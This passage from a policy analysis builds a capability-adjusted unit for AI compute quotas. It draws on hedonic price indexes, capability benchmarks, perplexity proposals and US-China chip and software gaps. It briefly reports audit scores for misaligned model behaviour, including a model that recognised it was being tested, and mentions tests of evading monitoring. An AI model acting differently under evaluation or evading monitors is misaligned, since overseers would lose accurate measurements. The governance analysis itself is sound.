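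Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) ran the best-known test of the official figures in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* They asked why the producer price index for microprocessors had almost stopped falling while the chips kept getting faster. They collected Intel's list prices for desktop processors introduced from 2000 to 2013 and, for 177 of them, found scores from SPEC, a nonprofit that publishes tests of how quickly processors complete standard tasks.

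Intel cut the list price of every model it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, but did so for only about 20% of the models it introduced from 2010 to 2012. The official index used matched models, so it fell more slowly once Intel stopped cutting most list prices.

Byrne and colleagues could not tell whether Intel's customers paid those constant prices or got larger discounts as a chip aged. Either way, few people pay an old chip's list price, so it is a poor guide to the market. Byrne and colleagues therefore used only the prices from each chip's first four quarters. The table shows the average price change per year.

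| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official producer price index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

The price of a given level of performance fell from $100 to $11 over the last four years according to the preferred hedonic index, but only to $78 according to the official index. The data did not cause this gap, since a matched-model index of Intel's desktop chips also fell only 5% a year.

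The Bureau of Labor Statistics switched to hedonic regression for desktop processors in its producer price index in January 2018. *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) describes a plan to fit a new regression every quarter, using data from only that quarter and the one before. The first regression, with 81 observations, showed a price increase of 0.7%. Its standard error implies a 95% interval from about −11% to +13%, so a single quarter's result is weak evidence of the trend.

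The index now uses the same method for notebook and server processors. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024), the index also corrects for a small bias that arises when statisticians convert logged prices back to dollars.

### Joining the periods together

Statisticians build a long-run index by multiplying the results of a series of two-period comparisons. The table does this with the yearly coefficients that Byrne and colleagues estimated, but omits their small correction for logs.

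| Years compared | Coefficient *d* | Price change | Index at end (2009 = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009–2010 | −0.438 | −35% | 65 |
| 2010–2011 | −1.027 | −64% | 23 |
| 2011–2012 | −0.450 | −36% | 15 |
| 2012–2013 | −0.251 | −22% | 11 |

Chain-linking also updates the weight of each product before adding the next period. Suppose buyers spend equal amounts on two kinds of chip, and one halves in price while the other stays the same. The index falls 25%. By the next year, buyers spend 80% of their money on the chip that got cheaper, and its price halves again. With the new weights, the index falls another 40%, for a total fall of 55%. With the original weights, the total fall would have been only 37.5%.

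The drawback is that an error in one link affects every later value of the index. Agencies limit this problem by revising their figures on a known schedule. The first estimate of US economic output normally appears about a month after the quarter ends. Two monthly revisions follow, then annual ones, with a more thorough revision about every five years. Producer prices can normally be corrected for four months. The main consumer price index is normally final when published, because many contracts and benefits depend on it.

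### Objections to hedonic indexes

The price of a characteristic can change quickly. In the regressions by Byrne and colleagues, the coefficient on performance was 0.91 for 2001–2002 and 3.95 for 2004–2005. These values imply that a chip with twice the performance cost 1.9 times as much in the first period and about 15 times as much in the second. Fitting a new regression for each pair of periods keeps old coefficients from distorting new comparisons, but leaves less data for each regression. Adams and Sawyer tested this trade-off on simulated chip prices and found that, with samples as small as those available for processors, a simple regression with one set of coefficients for both periods was more accurate than more flexible methods, even though it may be more biased.

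Regressions can also leave out characteristics that matter. After 2004, overheating kept Intel from raising clock speeds much, so it improved its chips in other ways, such as adding processor cores. Byrne and colleagues argue that their regression on technical characteristics missed much of this progress, and that measured performance is a better guide to what buyers get.

A single performance score also leaves things out. When government statisticians rebuilt the dataset for 2009–2013, they estimated that prices fell 45% a year using SPEC's score for one task at a time, but 30% using its score for many tasks at once. Byrne and colleagues had reported very similar results with both scores. A regression with nine variables gave a decline of only 9%. This larger regression predicted prices better, but it may not have measured price change better, because a regression can explain why some chips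 cost more than others in the same year and still miss improvements between years. The official index probably understated the fall in prices, but the evidence doesn't establish that the true rate was 42%.

Feenstra and Knittel argue in *Reassessing the US Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices* that hedonic methods may overstate the fall in PC prices, because buyers choose computers with future software in mind. Some of the power they pay for may be of little use until that software arrives. Testing computers on current programs shows what they can do now, but it doesn't remove this effect from the prices.

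Prices also reflect market power. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors had shrunk, so part of the fall in prices may have come from lower profit margins. This is a problem for anyone who uses a price index to measure technical progress, but not for anyone who uses it to measure what buyers pay, since cheaper chips benefit buyers whatever the cause.

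Analysts can change the result by choosing different variables. To limit this, staff who produce the producer price index select variables by cross-validation. They repeatedly fit each candidate regression to part of the data and test how well it predicts the remaining prices, then use the one with the smallest errors. Some judgment remains, because they require every regression to include a performance score.

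### Quality-adjusted prices for AI

Epoch AI's figure for AI chips is 49% more performance per dollar each year, so the price of a unit of performance falls about 33% a year. A hedonic index could also account for better memory and faster links, which this figure leaves out.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a hedonic index of the price per token for AI models, using 21,024 list prices and a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, quality-adjusted prices fell about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%), while a matched-model index fell only 7%. The average list price rose, so the whole decline came from better models.

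Like Intel, AI companies mostly give customers more for their money by releasing new products. Half of the price index's total decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

A 40% yearly decline means prices fall 1.7× a year, far less than the 5× to 10× that Gundlach and colleagues found for the best-value models. Part of the gap arises because Zhu's index covers the whole market. But even when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a given capability level, its price fell just 37 to 57% a year, depending on the level. The two studies also cover different periods and benchmarks.

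Zhu's result depends heavily on the capability scale. The estimated decline ranges from 29 to 59% a year across three ways of handling errors in the scale and two sets of benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks showed signs that models might have seen the questions during training. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it reduced the yearly decline from 59 to 32% in the version that treats the capability scores as exact. A price index depends on how far apart the models are on the scale, and those distances can change even when the ranking doesn't.

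Zhu's first version reported a decline of about 52% a year because it included August 2026, the only month with prices from live websites instead of archived pages. Models that appeared in both July and August had a median price change of zero, so most of the apparent drop came from the change of source. Zhu removed August after seeing the problem and published both results.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 51% a year. It also warns that AI agents use many more tokens per task, so the cost of completing a task could rise even as tokens get cheaper. Zhu tried to measure the price per task but could not establish whether it had fallen, because the only token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and had to be applied to every earlier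 month.

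## Building a capability-adjusted unit of compute

A price index converts this year's computers into an equivalent number of last year's. A capability-adjusted unit does the same for compute, by weighting physical compute by what it can achieve with current chips and software:

adjusted compute = physical compute × chip-quality weight × software-efficiency weight

Both weights equal 1 in a base year. The treaty fixes each quota in adjusted units, and at every review the review body converts it into physical compute:

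physical quota = adjusted quota ÷ (chip-quality weight × software-efficiency weight)

A holder with a quota of 10,000 adjusted units is allowed 10,000 H100-equivalents in the base year. Once the product of the two weights reaches 4, it is allowed 2,500. Inspectors still count physical compute, so they don't need to know anything about software. Parties that want capability to grow can raise the adjusted quota by an agreed percentage without changing the weights.

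### From reference tasks to a quota

The review body starts by choosing reference tasks and a pass mark for each. The tasks should cover several levels of difficulty and include some that the best models still fail. The choice of tasks is partly political. If the parties mainly fear cyberattacks, for example, hacking tasks should count for more than essay writing.

For each task, the body then estimates the least training compute needed to reach the pass mark with current methods. The estimate must include post-training and the compute used to train any larger model that the developer distilled, or it will repeat the accounting errors in the published estimates. Because few released models score close to any pass mark, the body should also arrange for holders to train test models with both last year's methods and this year's.

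Here is an example with invented figures:

| Reference tasks | Least compute, base year (FLOP) | Least compute, one year later (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short coding problems | 2 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 2× |
| Advanced science questions | 4 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 4× |
| Day-long software projects | 8 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 8× |

The geometric mean combines these gains into one number, the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. It gives the same gain whichever way the methods are compared, but an ordinary average does not. Averaging the gains gives 4.7×. Averaging the fractions of compute that the later methods need (a half, a quarter and an eighth) gives 0.29, which implies a gain of only 3.4×.

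The tasks don't have to count equally. If the software projects get half the weight and the other two tasks get a quarter each, the combined gain rises from 4× to about 4.8×. Parties should agree on the weights before anyone takes the first measurement, because afterwards each holder will know which weights favor it.

The body then multiplies the new efficiency gain by those from earlier periods, as statisticians do with price indexes. If efficiency rises 4× in the first year and 3× in the second, the software weight reaches 12. When models master a task, the body replaces it, but first it has to test both years' methods on the new task so that the switch isn't mistaken for a change in efficiency.

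Errors build up along the chain. If each yearly link could be wrong by a factor of two, the weight after four years could be wrong by about a factor of four if the errors are independent, or 16 if they all point the same way. The body can check for this by keeping a few base-year tasks and finding the smallest training run that produces a model able to pass them. However, this check covers only the easier tasks, and progress on those may not match progress on harder ones.

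Finally, the body publishes the weight with an error range and converts each quota.

### A gain of 4× that could be 2× or 8×

Suppose the chip weight stays at 1 and the body estimates that software efficiency rose 4×, with a range of 2× to 8×. For a quota of 10,000 adjusted units, the table shows the physical quota under each value and how many adjusted units that quota would equal if another value were correct.

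| Value the body uses | Physical quota (H100-equivalents) | Adjusted units if the truth is 2× | If the truth is 4× | If the truth is 8× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 4× | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 8× | 1,250 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The central value limits the error to a factor of two in either direction, so it suits parties that consider overshooting and undershooting equally bad. Parties that must not exceed a ceiling should use 8×, even though the holder might then get only a quarter of what the parties intended.

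Using the strict end of the range also gives holders a reason to share their training records. If better data narrowed the range to between 3× and 5×, the strict end would allow 2,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1,250, an increase of 60%. Under a rule that always uses the central value, a holder gains nothing from a narrower range. Holders may select data that lowers the estimate as well as narrowing the range, so the body should count only records it can check.

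The software weight should apply to the use quota because owners can't unplug chips as fast as software improves. If the quota adjusts automatically each month, a 4× yearly software gain means cutting it by about 11% a month, and the range of 2× to 8× means monthly cuts of 6 to 16%.

### Why chips and software need separate weights

TPP already counts a chip's arithmetic, so the chip weight should cover only what TPP leaves out, mainly memory and the links between chips. The weight depends on what the chips are used for. By Li's figures, a holder that had average chips and used them only to run agents would have had a chip weight of about 1.8 after one year, while the weight for a holder that only trained models might have stayed much closer to 1. With a software weight of 4, the quota would be about 1,400 H100-equivalents for the holder running agents and close to 2,500 for the one training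 models.

Hedonic regression suits the chip weight because every chip has a specification sheet and a price. The body could value a new chip on the day it goes on sale.

But a binding quota distorts those prices. Suppose an ordinary chip costs $30,000, and another with the same TPP but faster memory does 30% more work. Without a quota, buyers would pay at most about $39,000 for the better chip, because they could get the same extra work by buying 30% more ordinary ones. Under a quota in TPP, they can't buy the extra chips. If the work of one ordinary chip is worth $90,000 to a quota holder, the extra 30% is worth $27,000, and the holder would pay up to $57,000 for the better chip. A regression on these prices would count the better chip as 1.9 ordinary ones, although it does the work of only 1.3. The review body should base the weight on timed tests of real workloads and use prices only from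 before the quota took effect.

Software has neither a specification sheet nor a price. Nobody sells training methods on an open market, and no list of features shows how much compute a new method will save. The nearest thing to a price is the compute itself. A statistician can put it where the price would go:

ln(training compute) = *a* + *b* × capability + *dD* + error

*D* again marks the later period. If *d* is −1.39, reaching the same capability takes a quarter of the compute, and the software weight is 4. This approach roughly inverts the statistical method for measuring algorithmic progress and shares its problems of scarce data and laboratories of unequal skill. It also can't value a technique until someone has trained a model with it.

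The prices of AI services aren't a good measure of software efficiency. They include hardware costs and profit margins, and a quota that made compute scarce could raise prices even while software was improving. A body that relied on prices might then conclude that efficiency had fallen and raise everyone's quota.

### Capability indexes

The review body also needs a way to decide when two models are equally capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the broadest public candidate, because it places models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Its scores have wide error ranges. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that interval covers about half a year of progress, equivalent to a factor of 3 in compute if software improves 10× a year. Some of the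 error is probably common to all models and would cancel out when the body compares two of them.

Artificial Analysis publishes a simpler index, a weighted average of scores on a set of tests. It is easy to recalculate, but an average of percentages can't exceed 100%, so the firm has to bring in harder tests as models approach that limit. Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable, so a treaty body would have to link them itself.

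METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons instead. It records how long human experts need for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Hours of human work are easier for a diplomat to interpret than index points, and the scale has no ceiling. But as horizons grow, someone has to build tasks that take people days or weeks and pay experts to complete them.

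These measures can give different estimates of the pace of progress. According to Epoch AI, growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

The body could choose between measures by testing how well each one would have predicted later results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used such backtests to compare six ways of forecasting AI agents' performance. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted an intermediate measure, such as the main component shared by scores on many benchmarks.

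Stretching part of an index's scale doesn't change the result when the index is used to find equally capable models, because the body only has to know whether each model reaches a certain score. This is an advantage over Zhu's price index.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a 40% chance would score 0.92, and better models score lower.

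In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI developers use this measure in shared safety standards. The post, published on 22 November, included OpenAI's own scores. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central idea that developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

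OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman back perplexity as the measure, but they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

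Such limits would apply to models rather than compute, but a review body could still use perplexity to calculate a quota's software weight. It would train models with old and new methods and compare how much compute each method needs to reach the same loss. Loss usually falls smoothly as compute grows, so the body could use fairly small runs and extrapolate. It could also measure loss before post-training starts, and it wouldn't have to keep writing harder tests.

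Loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it can mislead comparisons between developers. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the page into 250 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their per-token perplexity. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead fixes this, as long as every developer uses the same text.

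A harder problem to fix is that perplexity covers only pre-training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. A software weight based on perplexity would have counted any compute OpenAI saved in pre-training and missed everything else.

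### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

First, loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which models practice tasks and get rewards for success. The table shows some of Kaplan's figures, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports them. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Each company measures loss on its own data, so losses are comparable only within the same company.

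| Model | Loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to show the least a model can do, not the most. The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 as it did before, while the ECI has not accelerated nearly as much. A weight based on loss would have been too low before 2026 and might now be too high.

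The second drawback Kaplan raises is that developers can easily make loss look worse. They can change how the learning rate declines at the end of training, add other training goals, or leave a mismatch between the format of the test data and the training data. These changes don't have to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. A bad ECI score is harder to fake, since the developer has to ship a worse product or lie. In the discussion of Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman also calls perplexity easy to game, while Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game. A quota that falls as measured progress rises would give its holders the incentive to understate progress that worries Kaplan.

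The third drawback is that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers toward small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning. Kaplan suspects this approach is less safe. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the smallest scored 3.19 for misaligned behavior and the largest scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan considers this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize it was being tested.

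A compute quota avoids some of this problem because reinforcement learning uses the same rationed chips. But if the software weight ignores gains from reinforcement learning, quota holders can improve their models that way without any cut to their allowance.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly gives AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring at least as much weight as the usual performance scores.

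The reply is also directly relevant to compute limits. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so California's SB 53 wouldn't cover them. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, though it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

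backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more, and guessed that the newest methods save about 3×, so that matching Claude Fable 5 would still take around 10^26 FLOP. Either way, a limit in unadjusted FLOP says less about capability each year, and a quota on total holdings keeps more of its force than a threshold because it also covers the experiments.

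### Can the unit survive its weaknesses?

Benchmarks saturate, but linking scores on old and new tasks solves this if the review body introduces harder tasks well before models master the old ones. If the old tasks saturate before new ones are ready, the review body can use perplexity until they are.

Developers can also train their models on the test questions, which makes progress look faster. Held-out tests are the usual remedy. The body writes tasks that it never publishes, runs them itself and retires them after a few uses. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. A treaty could require the same of every holder.

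Secret questions don't stop a holder from hiding what its models can do, which is the bigger risk when high scores shrink quotas. Kaplan argues that poor scores hurt sales, which would protect the index somewhat, but a military laboratory doesn't depend on sales. Holders might also overstate the compute behind a model to make their methods look inefficient. A use quota discourages this because every operation a holder reports counts against its allowance. A holder with allowance to spare could still do it, so inspectors should compare reported compute with the chips and electricity used.

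Efficiency gains also differ with scale, as in the invented table. A single weight of 4 would be too low for a holder whose runs are large enough to gain 8× and too high for one whose runs gain only 2×. The body can publish weights for several sizes of training run and give each quota the weight for the size closest to the largest run it allows. Separate weights for each state raise further problems, which the next section covers.

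The most serious weakness is that nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it. In November 2026, an internal Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. An index of released models would have missed that 6.9-point gain, which is larger than the gain from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Access to internal models lets the body see such gains sooner, but still only after training.

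This is a good reason to use the index only to adjust a physical quota. If a capability limit is the only safeguard, a developer can train a model that exceeds it and find out afterwards. Under a physical quota, the holder never has more than a known number of chips, and a faulty index changes that number by a limited factor at the next review. Stein-Perlman also prefers compute caps to limits on models, because methods keep improving while a capability limit holds developers back, and developers could apply all of that progress at once when the limit ends. An adjusted quota falls as methods improve, but only if the improvements show up in a model that the body has tested.

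### Weights for greenhouse gases

Climate treaties have long used weights to express emissions of different greenhouse gases in one unit. A gas's weight, called its global warming potential, is the warming that one ton of it causes over a set period, usually 100 years, divided by the warming from a ton of carbon dioxide. A country multiplies its emissions of each gas by that gas's weight and adds the results to report a single total.

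The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, estimates the weights, and the treaty parties decide which edition to use. In the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, from 2008 to 2012, methane counted 21 times as much as carbon dioxide, a figure from the IPCC's 1995 report. The second period used 25, from the 2007 report, and the Paris Agreement uses 28, from the 2013 report. A country with constant emissions of 100 million tons of carbon dioxide and 2 million tons of methane would report 142, 150 and then 156 million tons under the three values, a rise of 10%.

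Under Article 5 of the Kyoto Protocol, a revised weight applies only to commitment periods that the parties adopt after the revision. Countries therefore knew throughout the first period how their emissions would count, but the weights they used were 13 to 17 years old. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of refrigerant gases, sets its weights in the treaty text. It gives HFC-134a a weight of 1,430, the 2007 value, although the IPCC's later estimates have been about 1,300 and 1,530.

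Old weights do little harm there because the estimates change slowly. Methane's weight rose by a third between the 1995 and 2013 reports, or about 1.6% a year. Software that improves 10× a year improves by a third in a month and a half. Emitters also can't change how strongly methane warms the planet, whereas quota holders can affect both their efficiency and what the review body learns about it.

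The precedent is more useful for how the parties handled uncertainty and politics. The IPCC's latest estimate for methane is uncertain by about 40% either way, yet countries use the central value because they need one number. The choice of period matters even more. Using 20 years instead of 100 gives methane a weight of around 80, which would raise the total for a country with many cattle or gas wells far more than any scientific revision has. The parties chose 100 years and left the measurement to scientists.

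The parties to a compute treaty can likewise choose the reference tasks and their shares and leave a technical body to measure the weights. But the treaty can't adopt Kyoto's timetable. If the weights were updated only at the start of each five-year commitment period, progress of even 4× a year would multiply a quota's effective compute about a thousandfold between updates.

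## Applying one unit to states with unequal chips and algorithms

Two states with the same quota of 10,000 H100-equivalents can get very different amounts of AI from it. Unlike the effect of a ton of methane, the effect of a FLOP depends on who uses it. One state may have chips with faster memory, software that keeps them busier, or training methods that need less compute.

### Nvidia and Huawei chips under the same quota

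Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's B300 performs almost seven times as many 4-bit operations a second as Huawei's current model, the Ascend 950. It expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

A quota in TPP corrects for this difference in speed because it lets a holder with slower chips own more of them. The table shows what 10,000 H100-equivalents would allow. The 950DT is the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory. Epoch AI's bandwidth figure for Rubin is somewhat higher than the 19.2 terabytes a second given earlier.

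| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPP per chip | 8,000 | 54,000 | 140,000 |
| Chips within the quota | 19,800 | 2,930 | 1,130 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | 4 | 8 | 22 |
| Memory bandwidth of the whole quota (TB/s) | 79,200 | 23,500 | 24,900 |
| Chips in one fast-linked group | Up to 8,192 | 72 | 72 |
| Link speed per chip (TB/s) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

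The holder with Huawei chips gets more than three times as much memory bandwidth as the holder with B300s. Even with the cheaper 950PR, which reads only 1.6 terabytes a second, that holder would get about 31,700 terabytes a second in total. Running agents depends heavily on memory, so for that purpose an equal TPP quota may favor the state with the weaker chips.

The networking figures are harder to compare. All 72 chips in an Nvidia group can exchange data at full speed at the same time, though the speed drops ninefold outside the group. Chips in Huawei's much larger groups share links, so a chip may send data into the network at 1.0 terabyte a second without a distant chip receiving it at that speed. Huawei doesn't publish the measurements needed to judge how well its large groups work.

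Slower chips also cost more to buy and run for the same amount of computing. At Epoch AI's rough prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, filling the quota would cost about $396 million with Huawei chips and $117 million with Nvidia's. An older pair of systems indicates the difference in energy use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, each about a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell. Together they outperform Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but use 2.3 times as much power per operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. A quota in megawatts would therefore give the holder of those Huawei chips less than half as much computing as the holder of the Nvidia chips.

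Nvidia's chips probably achieve higher utilization, because its CUDA software is years ahead of Huawei's equivalent, CANN. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. The size of the gap is uncertain, but if Nvidia's chips reached 40% utilization in training and Huawei's 25%, equal quotas would differ in value by a factor of 1.6.

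A state may also be unable to fill its quota. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. At those rates, Nvidia could fill a quota of 5 million in about eleven weeks, while Huawei would need almost six years. China would need less time than that because it has other chipmakers and some access to foreign chips. But as long as its holdings stayed below the quota, a cut that forced the United States to switch off chips might not require China to switch off any.

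### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of open-weight models on hacking tasks at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

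Estimates of the lag vary widely with who measures it. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it found the model about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own published results implied only about two. CAISI's figure is more credible because it chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public, but CAISI is also an agency of one of the two states that would be negotiating.

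Chinese reports often give a gap in scores instead. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap reported in Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. A review body can't use these figures without knowing how much compute it takes to gain the last few points.

All the lags in months measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level is a forecast, and it could be longer or shorter than the lag.

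A lag in capability also differs from a lag in software, because the follower may have less compute. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as its Chinese rivals MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If frontier training compute grows 5× a year and software improves 10× a year, effective compute grows 50× a year, or about tenfold in seven months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore be seven months behind in capability even if its software were as good.

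This calculation is rough, since companies don't put their whole budget into one model, but it suggests that equal quotas might bring Chinese models much closer to the frontier. American negotiators would have to decide whether they could accept that before arguing about software weights.

### What distillation contributes

Some of the follower's apparent efficiency comes from distilling the leader's models. Ho's "weak guess" is that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens of data. The main limit is the size of the smaller model. On a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

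A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Ho's estimate fits their view better, because a gain of several times leaves much of a tenfold gap for other improvements to cover.

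American companies are now making distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that their safeguards have helped delay the next flagship model from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it also loses access to computing power abroad. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could reach nine months. A weight based on the lag at the time of signing could soon be wrong.

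### What a six-month software lag is worth

Suppose two states hold equal quotas in TPP, and one uses the training methods that the other had six months ago. If software improves by a factor *r* each year, the leader's effective compute exceeds the follower's by

*r*^(lag in months / 12)

At 3× a year, the follower's compute is worth 1/1.7 of the leader's. At 10× a year, it is worth 1/3.2.

The table shows how this could change by the next review, six months later. "Growth" is the increase in the follower's effective compute over those six months.

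| Follower's lag at the next review | Gap at 3× a year | Gap at 10× a year | Growth at 3× a year | Growth at 10× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 3× | 10× | None | None |
| 6 months | 1.7× | 3.2× | 1.7× | 3.2× |
| 3 months | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.3× | 5.6× |
| None | None | None | 3× | 10× |

To catch up completely, the follower has to make a year's progress in six months. In the 10× case, that means improving its software at a rate of 100× a year.

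Such swings are plausible. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the gap between open and closed models as a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and catch up. A review body that measured the lag just after a jump would get a very different answer from one that measured it six months later.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

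Frontier progress improves the best existing methods, while catch-up progress brings a follower closer to them. Ho lists three ways for a laboratory with little compute to use it more efficiently: invent better methods, reproduce other laboratories' methods, or train on their models' outputs. Only inventing better methods can take it past the frontier, and Ho doubts that such laboratories invent faster than rivals with more compute, which can run more experiments.

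Laboratories can reproduce new methods quickly. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several others built their own within months, some using several times less training compute. But a follower that learned everything about a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run.

Catch-up progress matters more for fairness between the parties, because it determines how long the difference between them lasts. A follower that catches up every few months has much less reason to complain than one that is always six months behind.

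Frontier progress matters first for limiting dangerous capability, because it determines when any holder can train a new kind of model within its quota. If the parties cut both quotas at the frontier rate, catching up can bring the follower level with the leader but not past it. In the example, the follower's effective compute starts at 1/3.2 of the leader's, grows tenfold in six months, and ends level with it. Using the follower's growth to set everyone's cut would leave the leader with less than a third of the quota it would have under the frontier rate.

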